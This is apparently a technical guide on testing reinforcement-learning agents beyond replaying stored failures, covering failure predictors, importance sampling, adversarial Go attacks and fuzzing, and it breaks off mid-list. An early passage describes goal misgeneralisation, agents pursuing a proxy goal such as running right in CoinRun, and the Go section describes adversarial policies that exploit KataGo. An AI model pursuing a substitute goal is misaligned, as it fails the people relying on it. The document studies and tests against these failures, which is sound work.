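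Adding more levels does not help if they all share the same misleading feature. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned only to run right collects it just as reliably as one that looks for coins. Both would pass any number of stored levels, but the first would fail if the coin were moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of failure, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a substitute goal that happened to fit the training environment.

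Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games, was meant to encourage skills that carry over to new levels. Agents trained on it still failed in slightly modified versions of its games.

More recent agents still do worse on new cases than on those they trained on. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) describes an agent that looks up its own past experience in an external memory. In 15-by-15 mazes with one to three goals, it did considerably better than every other method in the comparison, but its average reward fell from 0.65 in the 100 mazes it had trained on to 0.4 in 20 new ones.

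The choice of level generator matters, as well as the number of levels. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) compares robot navigation policies that each trained on one of four map types with a policy that trained on all four. The combined policy had the highest average success rate. On mazes and graph-like maps, it beat the policy trained only on that type, and on the other two types it came within 0.4 percentage points of the specialist. The study identifies the variety of generators as the most important factor in how well a policy generalises. Past failures from a single generator can't supply that variety, however many the developer stores.

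### Later training broke something that worked

A policy with only two weights is enough to show how an update that corrects one scenario can spoil another. Suppose it sets the steering to

steering = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ describe the scenario. In scenario A they are 1 and 0, and the correct steering is 1. In scenario B they are both 1, and the correct steering is 2. The agent passes if it is within 0.2 of the correct value.

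| | w₁ | w₂ | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 0 | 1.0, pass | 1.0, fail |
| After one update on B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5, fail | 2.0, pass |
| Weights that would pass both | 1 | 1 | 1.0, pass | 2.0, pass |

The update changes each weight by half the error times that weight's input. The error on B is 1, so both weights rise by 0.5, which fixes B but breaks A. More training on B would not fix A, because the error on B is now zero and the weights stop changing.

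The replay set contains only B, because A had never failed before. An agent that passes B but fails A therefore gets a perfect result. Running the set more often or in a different order would not reveal the failure.

Real policies have far more weights, which makes it easier to handle both scenarios, but they still lose some scenarios while learning others. The clearest evidence is in Xu and colleagues' parking log, where 30% of the final agent's failures were on scenarios previously recorded as passes, and chance explained little of this.

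The damage can also be temporary. Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid agent got worse partway through training and later recovered. If a developer had released a checkpoint from the bad period, it would probably have failed scenarios the agent had once handled.

### A stronger agent reaches new situations

An agent that fails early in an episode never experiences the rest of it. Suppose a track has three bends, and an early training checkpoint crashes at each one 90% of the time. In 1,000 episodes, it crashes about 900 times at the first bend, 90 times at the second and 9 times at the third. A finished agent that has mastered the first two bends reaches the third on almost every run. It may still have a weakness there, but fewer than 1% of the recorded failures happened at that bend.

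The finished agent reaches the third bends when it replays the old tracks, so a stored scenario can reveal a new fault. But nearly all of these tracks were stored because of trouble at the first bend, and their third bends may be no harder than average. For the same reason, a failure predictor trained on the log will mainly learn what makes a first bend difficult.

A pass-or-fail label doesn't show how an agent's failure has changed. If an early checkpoint drives off a track at the first bend and the finished agent drives off at the third, both runs are labeled as failures, and the original fault looks unresolved. Recording where each episode ended would show that training fixed the first fault and that the agent now has another.

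The navigation policies in *Beyond Specialization* show how the type of failure can change. The combined policy has learned to avoid collisions, but it runs out of time in 19.1% of mazes because it doesn't commit to a long detour when the direct way is blocked. A policy that hits a wall in the first few seconds ends its run too early to time out. The study attributes the timeouts to the policy's design, which reacts to current sensor readings and can't plan ahead. Giving the policy directions from a route planner helped more than any other change.

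A better average also does not guarantee better results in every condition. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five language-model agents in a grid game with noise and changing rules. Weaker models sometimes beat stronger ones when their strategy suited the kind of uncertainty they faced.

### Simple mazes that strong agents fail

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues looked for such failures in agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view (*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*). On average, agents of this kind perform about as well as people in randomly generated mazes.

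The local search starts from a generated maze, changes the layout, runs the agent and uses the result to decide which changes to keep. After enough rounds, it finds mazes in which the agent does very badly. Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple, and the agents still failed to find the goal.

Biagiola and Tonella point out that the search could produce mazes that the training generator never would. The results therefore don't measure how often the agents would fail in mazes like those they trained on. But they show that a good average doesn't rule out failure in particular mazes, so they matter to a developer whose agent will meet mazes from other sources.

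The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with very different network designs. This suggests that the agents shared a weakness, probably from similar training. A difficult maze found with one agent is therefore worth keeping as a test for the next.

### Go programs and a known attack

Research on the board game Go tests more directly whether an agent that has learned to handle its known failures is safe from new ones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent that could reliably beat it. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, and KataGo does not respond to the threat to the ring until it is too late to save it.

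The researchers trained this opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query the copy's network for its response to a position, but could not see the weights. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which starts some of the program's practice games from stored positions that show the attack. The share was 0.08% at first and later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

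For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained further until it could beat the improved defender or reached a compute limit. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network design with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

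The table shows how often each attack won. Visits measure how much the defender searches before each move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Stored positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Stored positions, May 2024 | Another retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
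| Nine rounds | Attacker from the round before | 256 | under 5% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained after the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New network type | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The stored positions stopped KataGo from losing to the attack they came from. In February 2024 its developer added positions from two of the newer attacks, but Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that beat the May 2024 version.

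The nine-round defender comes closest to an agent that has passed its whole replay set. With enough search, it usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that still included games from every round. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain why the defender still lost most games at 512 visits to the separately trained attacker, which took less than 5% of the defender's computing to train.

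Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. To a person, the variations are subtly different and about equally hard to defend against. The programs had therefore learned to deal with particular rings but not to recognise the danger in general, which is the same problem as in CoinRun.

The gift attack is a different type of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This would count as a new weakness only if older versions of KataGo could resist the same attack.

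The defences helped. At 4,096 visits, the original attack won 97% of games against the undefended program, while the separately trained attacker won only 4% against the nine-round defender. More search does not always help as much. The attacker trained after the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

These win rates describe a worst case that someone went looking for, so they apply most directly to agents that face opponents or people with a reason to make them fail. They can't be carried over to parking or walking, where nothing studies the agent and adapts to its mistakes. An opponent may not need much computing power to find failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for game situations where a strong policy does badly and doesn't require training an attacker.

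### Finding the cause of a new failure

When an agent fails a scenario outside the replay set, running saved checkpoints on it helps identify the cause. Each checkpoint needs several runs if the outcome involves chance.

| What the tester finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint reliably passes | Later training broke it |
| Earlier checkpoints fail sooner in the episode | The agent now reaches a situation it could not reach before |
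| Earlier checkpoints fail at the same point in the same way | An old weakness that the stored cases missed |
| The agent passes a stored case but fails slightly altered versions of it | The agent learned the case but not the skill |

More than one row can apply, and the causes call for different responses. Adding scenarios to the replay set helps when the existing ones missed an old weakness. It helps much less when a navigation policy can't plan a detour, and such a policy may need a different design.

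### Are known failures still the best tests to run?

A defender of failure replay can still argue that known failures are the easiest informative tests to run. They are already recorded and take little time to run, and no test can cover all 87 billion parking scenarios.

There is good evidence that failures recur, even across agents trained separately. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports on six training runs of a maze-solving neural network, all tested on the same 1,000 mazes. Together, the runs gave 33 wrong answers on only 20 different mazes. Four runs got one maze wrong, and three other mazes each had wrong answers from three runs.

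If no more than two runs failed on any other maze, a run had about a 23% chance of failing on a maze that another run had got wrong. The average failure rate across all mazes was 0.55%, so a known failure was roughly 40 times as likely as an average maze to expose an error. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents, because the network produces a whole path rather than acting step by step, and in 22 of the 33 errors the path was only two steps too long. But it agrees with what Ruderman and colleagues found in their mazes.

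How informative a test is depends on what the tester wants to rule out. Suppose an agent may have an old fault, which makes it fail 40% of the stored cases and 1% of random scenarios. It may instead have a new fault, which also makes it fail 1% of random scenarios but none of the stored cases. The table shows how likely the agent is to pass each test despite the fault.

| Test | With the old fault | With the new fault |
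|---|---|---|
| 10 stored cases | 0.6% | 100% |
| 10 random scenarios | 90% | 90% |
| 300 random scenarios | 5% | 5% |

Ten stored cases are better than 300 random scenarios at ruling out a known fault, but they provide no information about a new one, however little compute they take.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. But finding new attacks to add to the collection took 18 times as much computing as the defence during the nine rounds.

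Stored cases also become less useful as the agent passes them. In the example above, suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the old fault remains. The first stored case then has a 20% chance of failing. After eight passes, the next stored case has about a 0.7% chance of failing, compared with 1% for a random scenario if the new fault is present, so further runs are more useful outside the replay set. This calculation assumes that all the stored cases come from the same fault. A set with five unrelated kinds of failure would need about eight passes for each kind.

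## When replay finds nothing: searching from the failure record

After the agent has passed every stored failure scenario, the training log can still help the tester choose new ones. A failure predictor learns from the log which scenarios the agent tends to fail, then scores scenarios that nobody has run. Scoring a scenario usually takes a few milliseconds, so the tester can score thousands and run only those the agent seems most likely to fail.

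### Ranking random scenarios

Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on the scenario, agent and outcome of each logged episode. They described the agent with two numbers, its stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions. They left out the earliest episodes, keeping the last 150,000 of about 270,000 for driving and the last 200,000 of about 275,000 for the humanoid.

The search for a failure then works like this:

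1. Draw n random scenarios from those expected in use.
2. Score each one for the agent under test.
3. Run the agent on the scenario with the highest score.
4. If the agent passes, start again with a new draw.

The new draw protects against errors in the predictor, because a tester who always chose the highest-scoring scenario overall might run the same harmless one repeatedly.

For each run, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. They also tried one tenth and ten times those numbers. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure.

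| Candidates per run | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the usual number | 23 | 173 |
| Usual number | 5 | 33 |
| Ten times the usual number | 3 | 11 |

Even drawing the smallest number of candidates worked far better than random testing. With the usual number, finding a humanoid failure took six minutes, much of it probably spent scoring candidates. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

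The predictor needs data from weaker checkpoints because the finished agent fails too rarely. Even 300,000 episodes of the finished humanoid agent would contain only about three failures, which is too few to train a neural network.

In the idealised case where

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

the older failures teach the predictor g, the difficulty of the scenario. It still has little data on h, the weakness of the finished agent, but an error there does no harm. If its estimate of h is ten times too high, every score is ten times too high and the ranking stays the same.

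The predictor can learn weaknesses that appeared late in training only if the log contains enough late failures.

### Estimating the failure rate

This kind of search picks dangerous scenarios, so its failure rate is much higher than the agent's overall failure rate p. Importance sampling corrects for this by running risky scenarios more often than they would naturally occur, then giving each failure less weight.

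Let d(x) be the natural density of scenario x, meaning how common it is in use, and q(x) the density with which the tester runs it. After n runs, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ C_t · d(x_t) / q(x_t),

where C_t is 1 if run t failed and 0 if it passed. With f̂(x) as the predicted failure probability, Uesato and colleagues use

q(x) = √f̂(x) · d(x) / Z,

where Z is the average of √f̂ over natural scenarios. Each failure then has a weight of Z/√f̂(x).

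To sample from q, the tester draws a natural scenario and keeps it with probability √f̂(x). A scenario with a predicted failure probability of 0.04 has a 20% chance of being run, and one with 0.0001 has a 1% chance. The tester discards the rest without running them. To estimate Z, the tester scores a large random sample.

The variance of the estimated failure rate is smallest when scenarios are sampled in proportion to d(x)√f(x), where d(x) is the original probability density of scenario x and f(x) is its true failure probability. The square root favors risky scenarios, which contribute the most failures, but still leaves runs for the others. If nearly all runs went to risky scenarios, a failure anywhere else would have a huge weight and make the estimate erratic. The result follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the variance depends on the integral of d(x)²f(x)/q(x), where q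 is the sampling density.

The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is inaccurate. On average, each run contributes

∫ q(x) · [d(x)/q(x)] · f(x) dx = ∫ d(x) · f(x) dx = p.

The density q cancels out, and so do the predictor's errors, as long as q is positive for every scenario in which the agent can fail. If the predictor gives one of these scenarios a probability of exactly zero, the tester never runs it, and the estimate leaves it out.

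Suppose 1% of scenarios are hard, and the agent fails them a quarter of the time. It fails the others once in a million runs, so its overall failure rate is about 0.0025. With an exact predictor, about five runs in six go to hard scenarios. A failure in a hard scenario has a weight of 0.012, and a failure in any other scenario has a weight of 6. Random testing would need about 84 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

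Now suppose the predictor has missed a fault. One scenario in 1,000 belongs to a group that the agent fails half the time, but the predictor estimates the risk as one in a million. The true overall failure rate is 0.0030. A test of 1,000 runs has only about an 8% chance of including a failure from this group. The estimate will be close to 0.0025 in most tests and about 0.0085 in the few where such a failure occurs. These estimates average out to the true rate, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get one that is too low.

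Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. In driving, importance sampling needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. They take this as evidence that the predictor covered the agents' failures well, because the estimates would have varied widely if it had badly neglected a group of failures.

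For the humanoid, the saving is 34-fold for estimating the failure rate, compared with about 3,000-fold for finding a single failure. A tester looking for one failure can concentrate on the most dangerous scenarios, but an estimate of the rate has to include all the others too.

### Changing stored failures

Ranking can only choose from the scenarios that happen to be drawn. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, changes scenarios to make them more dangerous. It can start from a stored failure, even one the agent now passes, and alter it until the predictor gives it a high score. The agent runs the scenario only after that.

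Take their parking scenario with the goal at slot 20 and a starting heading of 0, which the agent failed in training but now passes. To decide what to change, Indago calculates the gradient of the predictor's score, which shows how quickly the score would rise or fall if each setting changed slightly. These gradients are invented:

| Setting | Change in score per unit |
|---|---|
| Heading | +0.60 |
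| x position | −0.02 |
| y position | +0.01 |
| Goal slot | −0.01 |

The heading has the largest gradient, which is positive, so Indago increases the heading by a random amount. For example, a heading of 0.2 might raise the score from 0.15 to 0.30, and a heading of 0.5 might raise it to 0.70. At 0.5 the car faces the opposite way, and the tester runs this version to see whether the agent really fails.

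The gradient is only a guide to small changes. Beyond 0.5, the car turns back towards its original heading, so a further increase might make the task easier. The units also matter, because one unit is a full turn for the heading but a single place for the goal slot.

Indago changes scenarios this way in two kinds of search. One of them, hill climbing, makes several altered copies of a scenario, keeps the copy with the highest score and repeats until time runs out. Biagiola and Tonella allowed 5 seconds per scenario for parking and the humanoid, and 30 seconds for driving. The search can get stuck at a scenario that no single change would improve.

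The genetic algorithm works on a population of scenarios. It picks pairs with high scores, swaps some of their settings and alters the resulting scenarios. For example, if the second scenario in a pair has a heading of 0.5, a swap can turn the parking car round in one step. The algorithm also replaces the lowest-scoring scenarios with other failures from the log to keep the population varied.

The table compares both searches with ranking. It gives the average number of failures per 100 scenarios, then how evenly the failures were spread over groups of similar trajectories (100% is perfectly even).

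| Task | Ranking | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 13 (23%) | 13 (59%) | 27 (29%) |
| Humanoid | 1 (0%) | 3 (54%) | 4 (44%) |
| Driving | 5 (38%) | 11 (87%) | 42 (13%) |

The percentages differ from those in the comparison with replay because the groups are different. Random testing found an average of one failure per task, with a spread of 12% in parking and 0% in the other two tasks.

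Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing for its variety and report that it found 50% more failures than ranking. That figure comes from rounded averages over the three tasks. The counts in the table give about 42%, and all the gain comes from the humanoid and driving tasks.

They attribute the difference to the type of scenario. Parking scenarios have few constraints, so ranking can generate and score many in five seconds. A humanoid scenario consists of 47 continuous numbers, and random draws rarely hit a dangerous combination. In driving, the rules for a valid track are complex, so changing a valid track is quicker than generating a new one.

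Biagiola and Tonella also ran the genetic algorithm without the stored failures, without the gradient and without either.

| Starting scenarios | Choice of change | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Random | Gradient | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Stored failures | Random | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Stored failures | Gradient | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The combination found the most failures in all three tasks. With hill climbing, though, the stored humanoid failures didn't help, as the search found 3 failures from stored poses and 4 from random ones. This fits the poor results of replaying past failures on the same agent.

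If the log contains few failures, the predictor can learn from near misses. Biagiola and Tonella trained a predictor to estimate how close each episode came to failing, and gave extra weight to the rare near misses. It found more failures, and more varied ones, than a predictor trained on pass-or-fail labels in both the humanoid and driving tasks. The failures' spread over the trajectory groups rose from 48% to 86% for the humanoid and from 56% to 80% in driving.

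This approach may not help when failures are plentiful. Xu and colleagues compared six predictors on logs containing 132 to 836 failures, and the one trained on a continuous measure was the least accurate in all three tasks.

### Keeping the new tests different

A search that only maximises predicted risk may keep finding the same fault. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended Indago to reward variety as well. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, scores each candidate separately on its predicted risk and its distance from the tests already chosen.

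Suppose the search has produced three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted risk | Distance from earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.90 | 6 |
| C | 0.40 | 7 |

A tester who cares only about risk picks A. B is nearly as risky as A and differs much more from the earlier tests. C differs only slightly more than B and is far less likely to cause a failure. B is the knee point, the best trade-off between the two scores. Choosing the knee point gave Bartlett and colleagues the best results in most of their experiments.

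Bartlett and colleagues report up to 83% more unique failures than Indago's genetic algorithm in driving and up to 40% more in parking, counting each group of similar trajectories once. The gains are probably smaller for a tester who has to choose the settings in advance, because they tried eight combinations of search algorithm, distance measure and selection rule.

Xu and colleagues found a smaller advantage in parking when they counted novel failures, those that match no failure in the log. Indago-Nexus found 5.7 per 50 runs, and the plain genetic algorithm, using a single predictor of the same type, found 5.4. Both results can be right because the two studies count different things.

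Changing the predictor can also help. *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis by Montero González (2025), replaced Indago's parking predictor with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Across 50 experiments, the genetic algorithm found 27.8% more failures with the new predictor, and the failures were more varied.

Oddly, the Bayesian network was not significantly better at telling failures from passes on the standard measures that combine both kinds of error. Those measures cover all the logged scenarios, while the search depends mainly on the highest scores. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, since Montero González tried 144 versions of the new network but used the original predictor unchanged.

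According to Xu and colleagues, a later version of Indago-Nexus, published in May 2026, compared five types of predictor on the same three tasks and found that the best one depended on the task. There may be no single type that is best for every task.

### Imagined episodes

A predictor trained only on scenarios and outcomes can learn that certain tracks are risky, but not how the car comes to leave the road. Xu and colleagues' method, DreamTest, also uses the observations, actions and rewards logged at every step. From these it trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what a given action will lead to next in a given situation. It also learns to imitate the agent. DreamTest can then play out a new scenario without running either the simulator or the agent.

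At each imagined step, DreamTest predicts the agent's action, its effects, the chance that the episode ends there and how likely that ending is to be a failure. The score for the scenario is

s = Σ_t P(the episode ends at step t) · P(failure, if it ends at step t).

In this invented example, the episode lasts at most three steps:

| Step | Chance of ending if still running | Chance of ending at this step | Predicted failure | Contribution |
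|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The total is 0.425. DreamTest imagines several episodes for each scenario and averages their scores. Using only one episode made the ranking significantly worse in all three tasks, especially in driving.

Xu and colleagues measured the ranking's quality by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the same as the failure rate. They obtained the correct answers by rerunning the final agent.

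| Task | Random order | Best other predictor | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Driving | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 |

DreamTest had the highest score in every task, although its lead on the humanoid task was not statistically significant. Its scores are still far from 1, so the agent will pass many of the scenarios DreamTest ranks highly.

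To find out what the imagined episodes contribute, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on the same model's representation of each scenario, without playing out the episode. Measured against the labels in the log, the driving score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 and the parking score from 0.156 to 0.121. The humanoid score fell only from 0.210 to 0.205. They suggest the likely reason is that a humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it stays up, while a car's outcome depends more on what happens during the episode.

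The imagined agent is an imperfect copy of the real one. It accounted for about 80% of the variation in the real agent's actions in the parking and humanoid tasks, but only 64% in driving. Since it learns from the whole log, it may also reproduce mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real agent's policy in future versions.

### Novel failures per 50 runs

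The table shows the best combination of predictor and search that Xu and colleagues found for DreamTest and for competing methods, with the average number of novel failures per 50 runs over ten repetitions. Every score comes from an ensemble that averages ten separately trained predictors.

| Task | DreamTest | Best rival | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 (genetic algorithm) | 0.019 |
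| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 (hill climbing) | 0.10 |
| Driving | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 (ranking) | 0.005 |

The differences in parking and driving are significant, but the humanoid difference could be due to chance. In all three tasks, the best competing method used a predictor trained only on scenarios and outcomes.

In parking, using an ensemble helped about as much as switching to DreamTest. A single simpler predictor found at most 5.4 novel failures, an ensemble of ten found 11.2, and a single DreamTest model found 10.2. A developer who already has Indago could therefore start by training several copies of its predictor.

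The best search also depends on the task. With the DreamTest ensemble, hill climbing found more than twice as many parking failures as ranking (14.5 against 6.6). In driving, ranking found 12.2 and hill climbing 4.7. All three searches did about equally well for the humanoid. On a new task, a tester could give each search ten runs before deciding how to use the remaining runs.

In the driving task, random testing found fewer than one novel failure in 50 runs, although the final agent had failed 12.8% of the logged tracks, a rate that would give about six failures. The reason is unclear, but the random tracks may have been easier than the logged ones. If so, ranking, which also draws new tracks, would have started with easier tracks than the searches that alter stored failures.

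### When a search returns old failures

In the driving search, DreamTest's genetic algorithm found 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of logged failures. The other 3.8 were novel and fell into an average of 1.1 groups of similar behaviour, while the 12.2 failures found by ranking fell into 4.8 groups.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was too accurate for this search. It identified the dangerous area around a stored track so precisely that the genetic algorithm stayed there. A less accurate predictor trained on a continuous measure led the same algorithm to 6.7 novel failures, perhaps because errors in its scores pushed the search elsewhere.

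Part of the problem may be that the genetic algorithm's population includes stored failures that the predictor saw in training. The algorithm returns the scenario with the highest score, so if a stored failure scores higher than every altered version, the search returns that failure unchanged.

Comparing each proposal with the log before running it would prevent exact repeats. In this experiment, that would have freed 33 of the 50 runs for other scenarios. The search could also avoid near-copies by lowering a candidate's score when it is too close to a stored failure. Indago-Nexus would need this change too, because it measures distance only from tests it has already chosen.

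### When the predictor is worth its cost

Training one DreamTest model took Xu and colleagues about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for driving. An ensemble takes ten times as long if the models train one after another. Indago's predictor took less than ten minutes to train. A trained DreamTest ensemble ranks 3,000 candidates in about 30 seconds.

Whether this saves time depends on how rare failures are and how long each run takes. For the humanoid, training the ensemble takes about 200 minutes. If a run lasts 30 seconds, the tester could complete 400 random runs in that time. At the agent's failure rate of 6.6%, about 26 of these would fail, more than the 21.5 failures that DreamTest found in its 50 runs.

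In parking, the agent fails only 1.4% of scenarios, so 400 random runs would produce about six failures, compared with 14.5 for DreamTest. A predictor is even more useful when each test needs a physical robot or a human supervisor. The developer can also reuse the ensemble for several rounds of tests on one agent.

A complete test with ranking took 2 to 30 minutes, including the 50 simulator runs, but hill climbing in driving took 30 to 40 hours. Hill climbing was slow because many stored tracks were close to the limits of what the rules allow, and its changes kept making them invalid. Ranking took less than half an hour on the same task and found more novel failures.

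### Failures unlike any in the log

All these methods depend on the log, so they are weakest where it has no relevant examples. Xu and colleagues tested this on a parking task with goal slots that the predictors had not been trained on. They also tested starting positions outside the range in the log. The table gives the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen pass, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

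| Parking scenarios | Indago's type of predictor | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in the log | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| New starting positions | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| New goal slots | 0.43 | 0.63 |

DreamTest worked well on new starting positions but much less well on new slots. The type of predictor Indago uses did worse than guessing on the new slots.

Uesato and colleagues used a predictor for the humanoid that makes this problem less likely. It compares a new scenario with the 32 most similar ones in its training data and calculates

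f̂(x) = (b + W_fail) / (2b + W_all).

Here W_all is the total weight of the 32 neighbours, W_fail is the weight of those that failed, and b is a small number that the predictor learns. Closer neighbours have more weight. If b is 0.1 and the neighbours all passed and are close, with a total weight of 20, the predicted risk is 0.1/20.2, or 0.5%. If they all passed but are so distant that their total weight is only 0.01, the predicted risk rises to 0.1/0.21, or 48%.

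Unfamiliar scenarios therefore rank near the top, and the tester will run some of them, but many may be harmless. This method also can't detect a new danger in a scenario that looks familiar, such as a third bend that earlier checkpoints never reached.

A developer can check how well a predictor works on unfamiliar scenarios before relying on it. For parking, the developer could remove every episode with a goal in slots 16 to 20 from the log, train the predictor on the rest and score the removed episodes. If the failures score no higher than the passes, the predictor is of little use for finding new kinds of failure, and the test runs it would have guided are better used for tests that do not need it.

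## Tests that do not depend on recorded failures

A tester may have no training log, for example because another company trained the agent. A log can also contain too few failures to be useful, or miss a kind of failure that appears only when the agent is in use. The tester then needs to get test cases from whatever other sources are available.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
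| Random tests | The mix of scenarios expected in use | Estimating how often the agent fails |
| Fuzzing | A way to alter scenarios, and the agent's rewards | Finding many failures |
| Boundary-first testing | The limits of each setting, and an idea of what is hard | Finding the first failure of a reliable agent |
| Reference-solution tests | A simulator in which a search program can solve the task | Testing how the agent gets out of danger |
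| Reusable suites | Several trained agents | Testing many agents on the same cases |

### Random tests and the 3/n rule

The tester first describes how often the agent will meet each kind of scenario in use, such as a nearly full car park. The tester then draws n scenarios from this mix, runs the frozen agent once on each and counts the failures.

If there are none, the true failure rate p may still be above zero. Setting the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives

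p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean runs, it is 0.1%. A few failures raise the bound but do not make the test useless:

| Failures in 3,000 runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |

The runs must be independent, so repeats do not count as new runs. If the tester runs 300 scenarios ten times each, and the agent always passes or always fails a given scenario, the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. The tester must also count every run, because restarting the count after each failure will eventually produce 3,000 clean runs in a row from almost any agent.

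The bound covers only scenarios that the simulator can produce. Suppose 2% of real parking attempts involve a shopping trolley in the way, and the simulator has no trolleys. The agent might fail all of those attempts, so 3,000 simulated runs without a failure show only that the overall failure rate is below about 2.1%.

Faulty sensors are another common omission. Gross and colleagues describe a lander whose sensors overestimate its height, so it fires its engines too late and crashes. Their tool, Gimitest, can add such errors to the agent's observations at every step. The tester still has to estimate how often the errors would occur in use.

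### Estimating unseen kinds of failure

A tester who has seen several kinds of failure may want to know how many more to expect. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next run will show a kind not seen so far:

U = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

Suppose a parking agent fails 12 of 1,000 random episodes:

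| Kind of failure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Hits the car beside the goal slot | 6 |
| Runs out of time at the wrong angle | 3 |
| Hits a car while turning round | 1 |
| Stops across two slots | 1 |
| Circles without approaching the goal | 1 |

Three kinds of failure occurred once each, so the estimated rate of failures of unseen kinds is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The overall failure rate is about 1.2%. If the developer repaired all five faults without causing new ones, the agent would still fail about 0.3% of the time, in ways the test has not shown.

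The formula works because a kind seen once belongs to a run that resembles none of the others. In this test, three runs out of 1,000 showed something that the other 999 did not. The next run should therefore show something new about as often. In symbols, if kind i occurs with probability p_i, the expected value of U is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1),

which is exactly the chance that a run shows a kind absent from n − 1 others.

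*STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to software testing, treating kinds of behaviour as an ecologist treats species. It cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n for n runs. For 1,000 runs, this guarantees only that the typical error is below about 3 percentage points, which is ten times the estimate in the example. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the count of three in the example is small enough that it could easily have been one or six by chance.

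The estimate also depends on how the tester groups failures. It would be zero if all 12 counted as one kind, because no kind would have occurred just once, and 1.2% if each counted as its own kind. The tester should therefore define the categories before looking at the results. As with the 3/n rule, the runs must be independent random draws, so the calculation cannot include results from replay or a search.

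When the agent has not failed, the tester can group the successful episodes instead, for example by the route the car took. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the estimate then gives an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error, because any failure would be a new kind of behaviour. If five routes each occurred once in 1,000 runs without a failure, that chance is at most about 0.5%. The 3/n rule gives 0.3% for the same runs, with a stated level of confidence, so it is the better figure to report here.

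### Fuzzing

Random tests rarely find failures in a reliable agent. In fuzzing, a program alters scenarios that have already run and keeps the promising results for further changes. Pang and colleagues published a version for reinforcement-learning agents in 2022, called MDPFuzz. It works as follows:

1. Draw random scenarios and run the agent on each one and on a slightly altered copy. The difference in total reward is the scenario's sensitivity.
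2. Choose a scenario from this pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
3. Alter it at random and run the agent on the result.
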